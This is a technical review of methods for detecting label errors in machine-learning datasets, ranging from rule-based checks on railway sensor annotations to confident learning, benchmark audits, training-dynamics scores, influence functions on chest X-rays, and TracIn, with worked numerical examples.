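The checker reads only the annotation files, not the images or point clouds. This makes it easy to use, since an annotation company can run it without handling the large sensor recordings. However, it cannot detect blurred images or workers who have no box. It also accepts a track line drawn half a metre beside the real rail, and a signal post labelled "person" if the box has human dimensions.

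Comparing annotations with each other would catch some of these errors. Neumaier and colleagues propose projecting each 3D box from the lidar data into the camera image and measuring its overlap with the box drawn there. This would reveal a worker whom annotators marked in the point cloud but forgot in the image. Another proposed check follows each object over time and would flag a person whose annotation disappears for one frame. Neither check helps if nobody marked the worker in any sensor's data at any time. Neumaier and colleagues call their scheme theoretical, and the successor report, *D7.6* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026), does not claim that the project ran the full set of checks on the data it released.

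Freund and colleagues give no recall, even for the nine kinds of error that the tool looks for. Annotating the same images again is one way to measure it. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports doing this for the pedestrians in KITTI, where crowd workers found 18% of the labels missing or inaccurate. Even the best detection methods missed up to 66% of these errors. Part of this work may already be done for OSDaR23, because Bätz and colleagues kept some of its annotations for their benchmark and extended or replaced others. Comparing the two versions could give a first estimate of the omissions, but it would have to separate real errors from differences in labelling policy. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged data, which Neumaier and colleagues also recommend, would put an upper bound on the errors that the tool misses.

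### How large the error rate is

The precision figures are the best-supported result, but they are less informative for some rules than for others. If the labelling guide requires a track number and the file contains none, the flag is correct by definition, so a precision of 100% mainly shows that the programmers implemented the rule correctly. The size rule's 96% precision is more informative because its limits could easily have been wrong.

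The errors are also good evidence that manual checking is unreliable for this kind of fault. A reviewer who looks at one image at a time is unlikely to notice that a mast is labelled "solid" in one camera's image and "structured" in another's.

Freund and colleagues divide the 35,931 errors by 1,651,208 annotation elements and conclude that 2.18% of the annotations and attributes contain errors. About 88% of these elements are attributes. Dividing by the 204,091 annotations alone gives almost 18 errors per 100 annotations. Neither figure is the share of faulty annotations, because one annotation can have several errors. Nor do they show how many separate mistakes the annotators made, since a wrong attribute can recur in every frame where the object appears.

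The 2.18% figure underestimates the errors in the dataset because it covers only those that nine rules can find. Any false alarms still included in the 35,931 errors would lower the figure only slightly, since a precision of at least 96% would leave more than 34,000 real errors.

### Where the false alarms come from

The size rule flagged a correctly annotated construction vehicle because its fully extended excavator arm made it taller than the rule allowed. Freund and colleagues accept a few such false alarms because looser limits would let more real errors through.

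The size rule also raises false alarms when the software estimates the train's movement inaccurately. The software has to correct for this movement to merge the point clouds, and a wrong estimate makes objects appear larger than they are. An oversized box around such an object fits the data, so it is not a label error. But the distorted input can itself be harmful, so a reviewer should not simply dismiss the flag.

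The horizon rule assumes that the ground is flat. If the line ahead climbs at gradient g, a point on the track at distance d appears f·(h/d − g) pixels below the calculated horizon, so points farther away than h/g appear above it. With a camera 3 metres above the rails and a 1% climb that begins at the train, a correctly drawn track crosses the calculated horizon after 300 metres. Annotators have to mark tracks at such distances because trains need several hundred metres to stop. The current version of the rule therefore allows tracks slightly above the horizon, by default up to 10% of the distance from the horizon to the top of the image. In an image 2,504 pixel rows high with the horizon halfway up, this is about 125 rows, so the rule accepts a track that extends 100 rows into the sky.

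Hamburg is flat, so the horizon rule would probably produce more false alarms on a mountain line. The other precision figures may not carry over to new data either, because the developers had already tried out their rules on the same recordings. An earlier article, *Automatisierte Qualitätsüberprüfung von Sensordatenannotationen* (Freund, Öz and colleagues, 2024), reported results for ten rules on a preliminary version of OSDaR23. Only 38% of the size rule's flags were real errors. The false alarms were often boxes that exceeded the limit by a few centimetres, and the article announced that the limits would change. A tenth rule flagged any sensor without annotations in a whole sequence, and 24% of its flags were real errors. Cameras that point sideways often record nothing but a noise barrier, so an empty file can be correct.

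The later paper no longer includes the tenth rule. The current version of the tool has a similar check for empty frames, but only for the centre cameras and the lidar. This avoids the problem with the noise barriers, but the check can't detect when annotators forgot a side camera. Both changes are sensible, but a fair test of the revised rules would need recordings from another region and another annotation team.

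### From a flagged error to a safer detector

Nobody has retrained a model on a corrected version of OSDaR23, so the effect of the 35,931 errors is unknown. Many of them may concern attributes, since three of the nine rules check only attributes, but Freund and colleagues do not say how many errors each rule found. Correcting the type of a mast would not affect an object detector that learns only boxes and classes. Other attributes could matter more. Neumaier and colleagues give the example of a person's pose, which may influence whether a train should brake. An error in the annotation of the train's own track could harm a system that learns the train's path from that annotation.

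In the follow-up report, a detector pre-trained on everyday photographs reached an average precision of 34.5 for persons in new railway scenes, but only 28.1 after further training on OSDaR23. Label errors could have contributed to the drop, but so could differences between the OSDaR23 scenes and the new ones. Only retraining on corrected annotations would separate these causes.

How developers correct the errors also matters. Freund and colleagues mention that developers could delete every faulty annotation, which leaves only correct ones "at the cost of completeness". For a person detector, this can be worse than the original error, because deleting an oversized box around a worker leaves that worker with no box.

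DB InfraGO's *Validating Scenes* asks suppliers to run the tool themselves, deliver data only if it reports no errors, and switch off a check only by agreement. This catches mistakes early, when they are easy to correct, but it makes a clean report weak evidence of quality. An annotator can satisfy the size rule by shrinking a box without looking at the point cloud again, or supply a missing attribute by guessing. An empty list of issues means only that the annotations break none of the rules, although the documentation states that it means "there are no errors present".

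### Checking seven million annotations

A newer dataset from DB InfraGO and the annotation company understandAI is much larger. Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles*, count 7,052,055 annotations in 88 minutes of recordings from a maintenance vehicle and a Hamburg commuter train. Quality control had five steps. The team first examined the raw data for problems such as poor calibration, then tested each new version of the annotation rules on sample data. During annotation, automatic checks flagged errors immediately. understandAI did the final checks before delivery, and DB InfraGO then reviewed a random sample of about 5% of the data.

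Unlike a rule, a reviewer who looks at the images can notice a worker the annotators missed. A random sample can also be used to estimate the error rate for the whole dataset, including kinds of error that nobody thought to write a rule for. But Diotallevi and colleagues report neither how many errors the reviewers found nor what share they would have accepted. Without these numbers, readers can infer little about the quality of the annotations from the 5%, which only measures how much work DB InfraGO did.

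The reliability of such a sample also depends on how the reviewers drew it. Five per cent of seven million annotations is about 350,000, but if the reviewers picked whole sequences, they saw only about 13 of 263 and had a 95% chance of missing an error confined to one sequence. Sampling individual frames from all sequences would have made such an error easier to find. In either case, the review alone corrects few errors, because most are in the 95% of annotations that nobody at DB InfraGO looked at.

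The annotation process also makes some missing labels hard to detect. The annotators first marked objects in the lidar data, and software then projected these annotations into the images of the other sensors, where the team checked and corrected them. This saves time and keeps the annotations consistent across sensors. But a distant person who reflects only a few laser pulses is easy to miss in the point cloud, and the camera image then has no box either unless someone adds one. Comparing the two sensors' annotations would not reveal the omission, because the person is missing from both.

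## Estimating label errors from model predictions: confident learning

If annotators miss a worker in an image, the annotation files contain no record of him, so a tool can find him only by examining the images. A trained network can do this quickly. If it gives "person" a high probability but the label is "no person", either the network or the label is wrong. Confident learning is a method for deciding when such a disagreement probably means the label is wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed it in *Confident Learning* for classification, where each sample has exactly one label from a fixed list, and released it as an open-source package called cleanlab.

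### From probabilities to suspects

The method needs the predicted probability of each class for each sample, from a network that was not trained on that sample, because a network that has memorised a wrong label would predict that label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang therefore split the dataset into four parts, train a network on three of them, record its predictions for the fourth, and repeat until every sample has a prediction.

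The next step sets a threshold for each class j. It is the average probability of j over the n_j samples that have the label j:

t_j = (1/n_j) · Σ p_j(x)

Networks are often more confident about some classes than others, so each class j has its own threshold t_j. Confident learning counts a sample as probably belonging to class j if its predicted probability for j is at least t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, it picks the most probable of them, and if none do, it leaves the sample out of the count.

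Take seven image cut-outs from a railway camera, and suppose that the network gives persons rather low probabilities because they are rare:

| Sample | Label | p(person) | p(no person) | Probable true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | person | 0.60 | 0.40 | person |
| 2 | person | 0.45 | 0.55 | person |
| 3 | person | 0.15 | 0.85 | no person |
| 4 | no person | 0.02 | 0.98 | no person |
| 5 | no person | 0.04 | 0.96 | no person |
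| 6 | no person | 0.26 | 0.74 | not counted |
| 7 | no person | 0.48 | 0.52 | person |

The threshold for "person" is (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.15)/3 = 0.40, and the threshold for "no person" is (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.74 + 0.52)/4 = 0.80. Sample 7 reaches the threshold for "person" but not the one for "no person", so it probably shows somebody the annotator overlooked. A simpler rule that compares each label with the most probable class would miss sample 7, because the model gives "no person" a probability of 0.52 and "person" 0.48. It would also flag sample 2, which confident learning accepts.

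The method then counts how often each given label occurs together with each probable true class:

| | Probably person | Probably no person | Samples with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "person" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Labelled "no person" | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The second row counts only three of its four samples, because sample 6 reached neither threshold. A calibration step scales each row to match its number of samples, which changes the second row to 1.33 and 2.67. The estimated number of label errors is then 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 out of seven. On a real dataset, the same calculation gives developers an estimated error rate for each pair of classes before anyone reviews a label.

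The last step ranks the suspected label errors by margin, which is the predicted probability of the given label minus the highest predicted probability of any other class. Lower margins are more suspicious, so a reviewer would see sample 3 (−0.70) before sample 7 (0.04).

The choice of which samples to rank matters for rare classes. By default, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang rank only the samples that the count matrix marks as suspect. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used the matrix only to estimate the number of errors, then took that many samples with the lowest margins from the whole dataset. In the example, this would select samples 3 and 2 and leave out sample 7, the overlooked person. The thresholds correct for low confidence in a class, and ranking the whole dataset by margin loses that correction.

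### When the flags are exactly right

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a particular wrong label depends only on a sample's true class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". The assumption allows for this difference, but it also implies that a dark or blurred picture of a leopard is as likely to be labeled "jaguar" as a clear one.

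Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that under this assumption the method can identify the label errors exactly. Their first theorem has two conditions:

1. The predictions are ideal. If annotators label 10% of persons as "no person", the network gives every person a probability of exactly 0.1 for "no person".
2. The correct label dominates. A person gets the label "person" more often than any other label, and persons get this label more often than members of any other class do.

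With two classes, this works because all persons have the same probability for "person" and all other samples share a lower one. The threshold is an average of these two values, so it lies between them, and every person labelled "no person" has a probability above it.

No real network makes ideal predictions. A second theorem allows an error in every prediction, as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold and no sample reaches more than one threshold. This result is more realistic, but its condition is hard to check, because a developer who knew that every prediction was on the correct side of its threshold would already know which labels were wrong.

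The guarantee fails when night scenes have more errors than day scenes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cut-outs of people by day, 200 of people at night and 1,000 with nobody in them. Annotators miss 5% of the people by day (50) and 60% of those at night (120), and make no other mistakes. If the network learns these rates perfectly, it gives "person" a probability of 0.95 for people by day, 0.40 for people at night and 0 for empty scenes.

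The threshold for "person" is then about 0.91, because most samples with that label are from the daytime, and the threshold for "no person" is about 0.92. All 50 people overlooked by day reach 0.91, so the method flags them. People at night have probabilities of 0.40 for "person" and 0.60 for "no person", which are below both thresholds. The method therefore flags none of the 120 people overlooked at night and estimates a total of 56 errors instead of 170. If the same 170 omissions had been spread evenly across day and night, every person would have had a probability of 0.86, equal to the threshold, and the method would have found all the omissions.

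This underestimate matters when developers use confident learning as evidence in a safety case, as one team has done for a train's track detector. In the example, developers can correct it by computing separate thresholds for night scenes. This lowers the threshold for "person" to 0.40, which all 120 omissions reach. But the developers have to suspect that light affects the error rate and know which images were taken at night.

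### Artificial and real errors

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang measured precision and recall on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after deliberately mislabeling some of the images. With 20% of the labels wrong, the default version of the method reached a precision of 67% to 70% and a recall of 86% to 88%. These figures are probably close to the best case, because they drew each wrong label according to the image's true class, which is how the method assumes errors arise.

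The same experiment gives direct evidence of harm, which the tests of ECS and QI² lacked. A network trained on the corrupted labels classified about 78% of the test images correctly. Removing the flagged samples before training raised accuracy to 91%. The gain was much smaller on the real label errors in ImageNet, where removing flagged training images improved accuracy only moderately, but up to 10% of the training set could be removed without reducing accuracy.

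A manual check of 500 flagged ImageNet images found that 58% had a problem. This figure includes images that show several objects or belong to overlapping classes, so it is not the precision for label errors. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "tub" and "bathtub", and confident learning counted 539 images labelled "tub" that probably belonged to "bathtub". Relabelling such images one by one would be the wrong response because the fault lies in the list of classes.

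### The audit of ten benchmarks

The 2021 audit applied confident learning to ten popular datasets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. It concentrated on test sets, whose labels researchers had usually assumed were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had five crowd workers review each flagged sample, or each of a random selection in the two largest datasets. The workers saw the sample with clear examples of the given class and the class the network had predicted, then chose the given label, the predicted one, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it alone.

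| Dataset | Flags reviewed | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
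| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average (54% in the conference version of *Pervasive Label Errors*), but the share ranges from 15% to 90% across datasets. It is lowest on MNIST, where so few labels are wrong that most disagreements between the network and the labels are the network's mistakes. Many of the false alarms are unusual samples with correct labels, such as a picture of a runway taken from inside a cockpit and labelled as an airplane.

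The error rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged samples. To estimate how many errors the method had missed, the team had experts review one flagged and one unflagged ImageNet image for nearly every class. The experts spent about 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 for the crowd workers. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller conclude that closer to 20% of all labels are wrong, not 6%.

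The method's recall, roughly estimated from these figures, was only about a quarter. Flagged errors make up about 0.11 × 41% = 4.5% of all images, and unflagged errors about 0.89 × 16% = 14%. Many of the missed errors are photographs that show two classes at once. If only images with a single, clearly better label count as errors, recall rises to about 40%, which is less than half the method's recall on artificial errors.

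Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognise. Audit design has also changed. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators search whole images, not only the flagged places, so they could measure recall on thousands of real errors. This takes far more work, but it avoids the audit's main weakness, that the same method chose the samples and supplied the corrected labels.

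### Boxes and masks

Confident learning cannot be applied directly to an object detector's training data. It compares a given label with a predicted one, but a person the annotators overlooked has no given label and so cannot be entered in the count matrix. Tools for object detection therefore look for boxes that the detector predicts but that match no annotated box.

Most tools differ in how they rank these candidates:

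- Loss inspection uses the training loss. It needs a two-stage detector, and it flags places where the classification or position loss against the annotation is high, such as an unmarked worker whom the detector recognises.
- ObjectLab, from the company behind cleanlab, scores overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes separately. In its original form it considers only very confident predictions, above 0.95, when it searches for overlooked objects.
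- MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether each predicted box is correct. It flags a box that overlaps too little with any annotation but that the second model rates as probably correct.

Penquitt and colleagues tested all three on real errors and compared them with a simple ranking by the detector's confidence. The table gives precision and recall:

| Method | KITTI | Cityscapes | COCO | Pascal VOC |
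|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 57% / 62% | 28% / 44% | 38% / 51% | 37% / 54% |
| Loss inspection | 21% / 25% | 19% / 41% | 14% / 31% | 7% / 14% |
| ObjectLab | 41% / 34% | 24% / 39% | 35% / 28% | 29% / 23% |
| MetaDetect | 51% / 16% | 24% / 34% | 30% / 33% | 43% / 31% |

The simple ranking has the best balance of precision and recall on all four datasets. The comparison is not entirely fair to loss inspection, which had to use Cascade R-CNN as its detector while the other methods used Grounding DINO. All the figures are also somewhat optimistic because the team chose the cut-off for each method that gave the best result on the known errors. Developers with a new dataset would have to choose the cut-off without knowing the errors.

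Ranking a detector's candidates cannot recover a person the detector never proposed. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that the original KITTI annotations had 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian boxes under one definition. Reviewing every candidate from the detector YOLOX would have revealed 186 of them (56%), and reviewing every candidate from Cascade R-CNN would have revealed 260 (79%). These percentages are the highest recall that any ranking method could reach with each detector.

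Reviewing the candidates can also make a dataset worse. The cheapest procedure in the same work asked 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian, and it introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. Results improved when one group decided whether the object was a real human and another decided what the person was doing, and when unclear cases went to additional reviewers. With few votes per box, chance alone can decide whether a doubtful object is labeled a pedestrian.

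Segmentation datasets label every pixel, so the pixels of an overlooked worker are still labelled, but as background, such as "vegetation". In principle, confident learning could treat each pixel as a sample. However, it would probably flag many pixels along the outlines of correctly labelled objects, where both annotators and networks are imprecise, so a useful tool has to group pixels into objects.

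*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a single method for boxes and masks. It trains a network on labels with deliberately introduced errors so that it learns to detect missing objects, wrong classes and invented objects. The paper reports 459 label errors in Cityscapes. Penquitt and colleagues found 3,603 there, most of them missing boxes, even under their stricter definition. The two counts may cover different images and use different rules, so their ratio does not measure recall, but the gap is a reason not to treat 459 as the total. Training on artificial errors is also risky, because the detection methods that Penquitt and colleagues tested had performed well on artificial errors but did poorly on real ones.

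### How a network learns a wrong label

Confident learning uses predictions from a finished network. Other methods record how the prediction for each sample changes while the network trains on it. Pleiss and colleagues proposed one of the best-known measures, the area under the margin, in 2020. It averages a sample's margin over all T passes through the training data, using the network's raw scores z:

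AUM(x) = (1/T) · Σ (z_label − highest other z)

A network first learns the patterns that many samples share. If a signal post is wrongly labelled "person", thousands of correctly labelled posts push its score towards "no person", and its margin stays negative until the network memorises the wrong label late in training. To choose a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues assign some samples to an invented class. Those labels are certainly wrong, so their margins show what margins wrong labels typically have on that dataset.

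Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in the same year, groups samples by the average probability the model assigns to the given label over the course of training, and by how much that probability varies. Samples with a high average and little variation are easy to learn, and those with a lot of variation are ambiguous. Samples with a low average and little variation are hard to learn, and label errors tend to fall in this last group.

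Rare but correctly labelled samples collect there too. Suppose the margins of an ordinary standing person over four passes are 1, 3, 5 and 7, averaging 4. The mislabelled signal post might have −3, −3, −1 and 1, averaging −1.5, and the only image of a person lying on the track might have −3, −2, −1 and 1, averaging −1.25. Many similar-looking samples with another label outweigh each of these two, and the network fits them only after it has learned the rest. As with ECS, the score alone does not show which sample is mislabelled.

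Engineers can tell the two cases apart by adding correctly labelled data. If they add twenty images of people lying on the track, the margin of the original image should rise. If they add twenty images of signal posts, the margin of the mislabelled signal post should fall further.

### Errors the network has learned

All these methods rely on the network giving the wrong label a low probability. But when annotators overlook a share q of a recognisable group, the network's probability for "person" settles near 1 − q, so the loss on an overlooked person is about −ln q. This loss is 2.30 at q = 0.1, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.11 at q = 0.9, and it reaches zero when they overlook the whole group. The signal therefore disappears for the groups to whom the trained detector is most dangerous.

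Cross-validation stops a network from memorising an individual label, but it does not solve this problem, because each part of the dataset contains the same mistake. A network trained on three parts repeats it on the fourth. Methods based on training dynamics also miss the mistake, because a consistently wrong label is as easy to learn as a correct one.

The 2021 audit contains some evidence that networks learn annotators' mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller tested 34 networks on 1,428 ImageNet validation images for which the crowd workers had agreed on a better label. None of the networks had trained on these images. NASNet-large, the most accurate network by the original labels, predicted the original, incorrect label for 19.6% of the images and the corrected label for 66.3%. The much smaller ResNet-18 predicted the original label for 6.5% and the corrected label for 82.4%.

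This suggests that a more powerful network can be worse at detecting systematic errors, though there are other possible explanations. The workers could confirm only corrections that a ResNet-50 had proposed, which may favour similar networks such as ResNet-18. Designers may also have tuned the larger networks on this validation set, as acknowledged in the audit.

A network trained on other people's labels is less likely to repeat the mistake. This may be one reason confidence ranking worked best on KITTI, where it used Grounding DINO rather than a detector trained on KITTI's annotations. For railway data, developers could use a detector trained on road scenes. But its training data may include few people beside a track at night, in which case it would miss the same workers.

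In the remaining check, people search complete images that have no flags, using a separate random sample for each condition that might hide a systematic error. If reviewers search 300 random night images and find no unmarked person, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the night images contain one. This holds only if the reviewers notice everyone, so they should finish their own search before seeing the existing boxes or the detector's predictions.

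## Tracing errors to their training samples: influence functions on chest X-rays

When a detector misses a track worker in a test image, its developers will want to know which training samples contributed to the miss. The tools described so far search for suspicious labels but do not link them to particular failures. Influence functions make this link by estimating how the loss on one test image would change if a given training sample had more weight or were removed. Statisticians began using this kind of analysis in the 1970s, mostly on small datasets, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks. In 2026, researchers in Denmark used it to look for wrong labels in chest X-rays.

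### Giving one sample more weight

Let z₁ to z_n be the training samples, θ the network's weights and L(z, θ) the loss on sample z. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(z_i, θ)

Now give one sample z a small extra weight ε. The new weights θ̂_ε minimise R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), and since the gradient is zero at a minimum,

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

For a small ε the weights move only a little, by an amount Δ. The first term is then approximately HΔ, because ∇R was zero at the old weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term is approximately ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for Δ gives

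Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient gives the direction in which z pushes the weights, and the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the effect of the other samples. z can shift the weights a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply, because even a small shift there raises the loss on the other samples a lot. When Koh and Liang left out H⁻¹ for a model that separates handwritten ones from sevens, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

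Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence of z on a test sample:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

With this sign convention, a positive influence means that extra weight on z raises the test loss, so z harms that prediction. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, which changes the test loss by about −I/n. Publications differ on the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score marks a sample that supports the prediction, so readers of a list of "top" samples have to check which convention applies.

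### A mean fitted to five numbers

A model with a single parameter θ predicts θ for every sample and is trained on the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Minimizing the average squared loss, ½(x − θ)², sets θ to the mean, 2. At that value, the gradient for the 6 is θ − x = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so adding weight ε to the 6 shifts θ by about 4ε. Removing the 6 means ε = −1/5, which gives a predicted shift of −0.8, from 2 to 1.2. The actual shift is −1, because the mean of the remaining four numbers is 1.

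The prediction falls short because the shift is not proportional to ε. The exact shift is 4ε/(1 + ε), and the influence function uses only its slope at ε = 0. This means it uses a Hessian that still includes the 6. Removing the 6 makes the Hessian smaller, so the estimate moves further than predicted. For a mean, the true shift from removing one of n samples is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one. This factor is 1.25 here but only 1.0001 for 10,000 samples, so the error hardly matters when developers remove one sample from a large dataset. It matters more when they remove many, since removing 20% of a dataset gives a factor of 1.25 whatever the dataset's size.

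Estimating the effect on a test loss involves another approximation. For a test sample with the value 1, the loss is 0.5 before the 6 is removed and 0 afterwards. The influence of the 6 on this sample is 4, so the predicted change is −0.8, even though a squared loss cannot fall below 0. The sign of the estimate is correct and shows that the 6 is harmful, but the size is unreliable when removing a single sample changes the model this much.

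### Flipped labels in digits and X-rays

The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute. ResNet18, the network in the X-ray study, has 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would fill nearly 500 terabytes. Koh and Liang avoid computing it by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient directly. They also add a small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, a step called damping, because a network's Hessian often has no usable inverse. They checked the result on a network with just 2,616 weights by removing each of the 100 most influential samples in turn and training further. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

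In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used a cruder approximation of influence that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian. They took the fours and nines from MNIST, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a network with three convolutional layers. For each training image, they averaged its influence over all the test images that the network had misclassified. They suspected the training images with a high average of being mislabelled.

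At a threshold of 0.5, this flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the others. The training set had 5,842 fours and 5,949 nines, so that is about 1,070 flipped and 42 correct labels, a precision of roughly 96%. This is an excellent result, but developers who don't know which labels are wrong would not know where to put the threshold. Jørgensen and colleagues had also picked this network because it was the most clearly sensitive to flipped labels. Its accuracy dropped when they trained it on them, which is direct evidence that these errors harm it, but other networks may be less affected.

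Jørgensen and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CheXpert, a large public dataset of chest X-rays, to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They changed 20% of the positive labels to negative and calculated the Hessian for the network's last layer only. Images with flipped labels again tended to have higher influence, but many correctly labelled images also had high influence, so no threshold separated the groups as cleanly as on MNIST. They suggest that the network may not have learned the complex structures in the images, and that the last layer may be a poor substitute for the whole network.

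They also show the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified X-ray, three of which had flipped labels. They consider this more than expected by chance, because only 20% of the training samples were flipped. But ten images drawn at random would include two flipped ones on average, and 32% of such draws would include three or more. The comparison is also uncertain because the paper describes the flipping both as 20% of the positive labels and as 20% of all training samples. If only positives were flipped and they make up half the dataset, the overall share is 10%, and 7% of draws would include three or more. Neither figure would make the result convincing, even if the X-ray had been chosen at random.

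A single case can still be informative when the result is extreme. For the misclassified digit 9 in the paper, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels, which is practically impossible by chance. This shows that influence can be used to trace an error to its cause, but not how often that works. For X-rays, a better measure would be the share of flipped labels among the ten most harmful training images, averaged over all misclassified X-rays.

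### Harmful samples with correct labels

A training sample can harm a prediction even when nothing is wrong with the sample. Jørgensen and colleagues also trained a network on the original, unflipped digits and looked at a four that it had mistaken for a two. Six of the ten most influential training images were harmful, and all six were twos that resembled the misclassified four. Deleting them might correct this error but cause new ones among the twos. Developers who want to remove samples should therefore average each sample's influence over the whole test set, because an average over misclassified images alone leaves out the correct predictions that the sample supports.

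Koh and Liang created a more serious case with hospital records, using a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three who had returned were harmful and the fourth was helpful.

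All four records were correct. The fault was that the dataset included too few children, and the right response would have been to collect data on more of them. None of the label checks described earlier would have identified this as a fault in the dataset, but influence functions directly identified the group concerned.

### Self-influence and common mistakes

Measuring influence on test errors requires reliable test labels. If the same annotators labelled the test images and made the same mistakes, a correct prediction could count as an error, and the correctly labelled training samples that led to it would look harmful. Koh and Liang therefore also used self-influence, a sample's influence on its own loss, which needs no test set. In the five-number example, removing the 6 raises its own loss by a predicted 3.2, while removing a 1 raises that sample's loss by only 0.2. A mislabelled sample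 tends to have high self-influence because few other samples support its label.

They tested this on 4,147 emails after flipping 10% of the spam or non-spam labels. A simulated reviewer found the flipped labels faster by checking emails in order of self-influence than by checking those with the highest training loss first.

Self-influence fails for common mistakes, as the loss does, but influence on a trusted test image need not. Suppose m of the n training samples show persons in front of a tunnel, that annotators overlooked a share q of them, and that a single weight sets the network's score for this group. As in the earlier calculation, the network's probability for each of them is then p = 1 − q, and the gradient is p for an overlooked person and p − 1 for a marked one. The group's Hessian is (m/n)·p(1 − p). Inserting these into the formula gives the following values, in units of n/m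 and without the sign:

| Share overlooked | Self-influence, overlooked person | Self-influence, marked person | Influence of an overlooked person on a correctly labelled test person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 1 |

When annotators overlook 90% of the people in front of tunnels, reviewers who use self-influence to find errors are led to the few correct labels. The influence on a correctly labelled test person does not depend on how common the mistake is. A small, carefully checked test set that includes people in front of tunnels could therefore reveal an error that neighbour comparisons and confident learning would miss.

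But this calculation uses the exact Hessian. Damping can hide a small group almost completely, because λ is much larger than the group's own Hessian. If the group makes up 0.1% of the training set, annotators overlooked 90% of it and λ is 0.01, the influence of each overlooked person falls from 1,000 to about 9. And if annotators overlooked everyone in the group, removing one sample would help nobody, since no correct example would remain.

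### Adding up the steps of training

Influence functions look only at the finished network. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, follows the whole training process. A training step of size η on sample z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which changes the loss on a test sample by about −η∇L(z_test)·∇L(z). If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step on z lowers the test loss. Repeating this calculation for every step would take too long, so TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the weights θ_t that developers save during training:

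TracIn(z, z_test) = −Σ η_t ∇L(z_test, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

Pruthi and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, so a positive score marks a helpful sample in their paper, but here it again marks a harmful one. The method needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

A sample's TracIn score can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose the model for the five numbers starts at θ = 0, with a step size of 0.1 and checkpoints at θ = 0 and θ = 2. At the first checkpoint, a step on the 6 moves the estimate up towards the test value of 1, which contributes −0.6. At the second, the estimate is already too high, so a step on the 6 moves it further from 1 and contributes +0.4. The sum is −0.2, so TracIn rates the 6 as slightly helpful, although removing it would reduce the test loss to zero. TracIn measures a sample's effect during training, which may include changes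 that other samples would have produced without it.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn's self-influence ranking on CIFAR-10. They gave 10% of the training images the incorrect label that a trained network scored highest, which is harder to detect than a random one. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. A reviewer who checked TracIn's first 20% would find a wrong label on more than 40% of the images. The wrong labels had lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%, and correcting those found by TracIn recovered more of the lost accuracy than correcting those found by influence functions.

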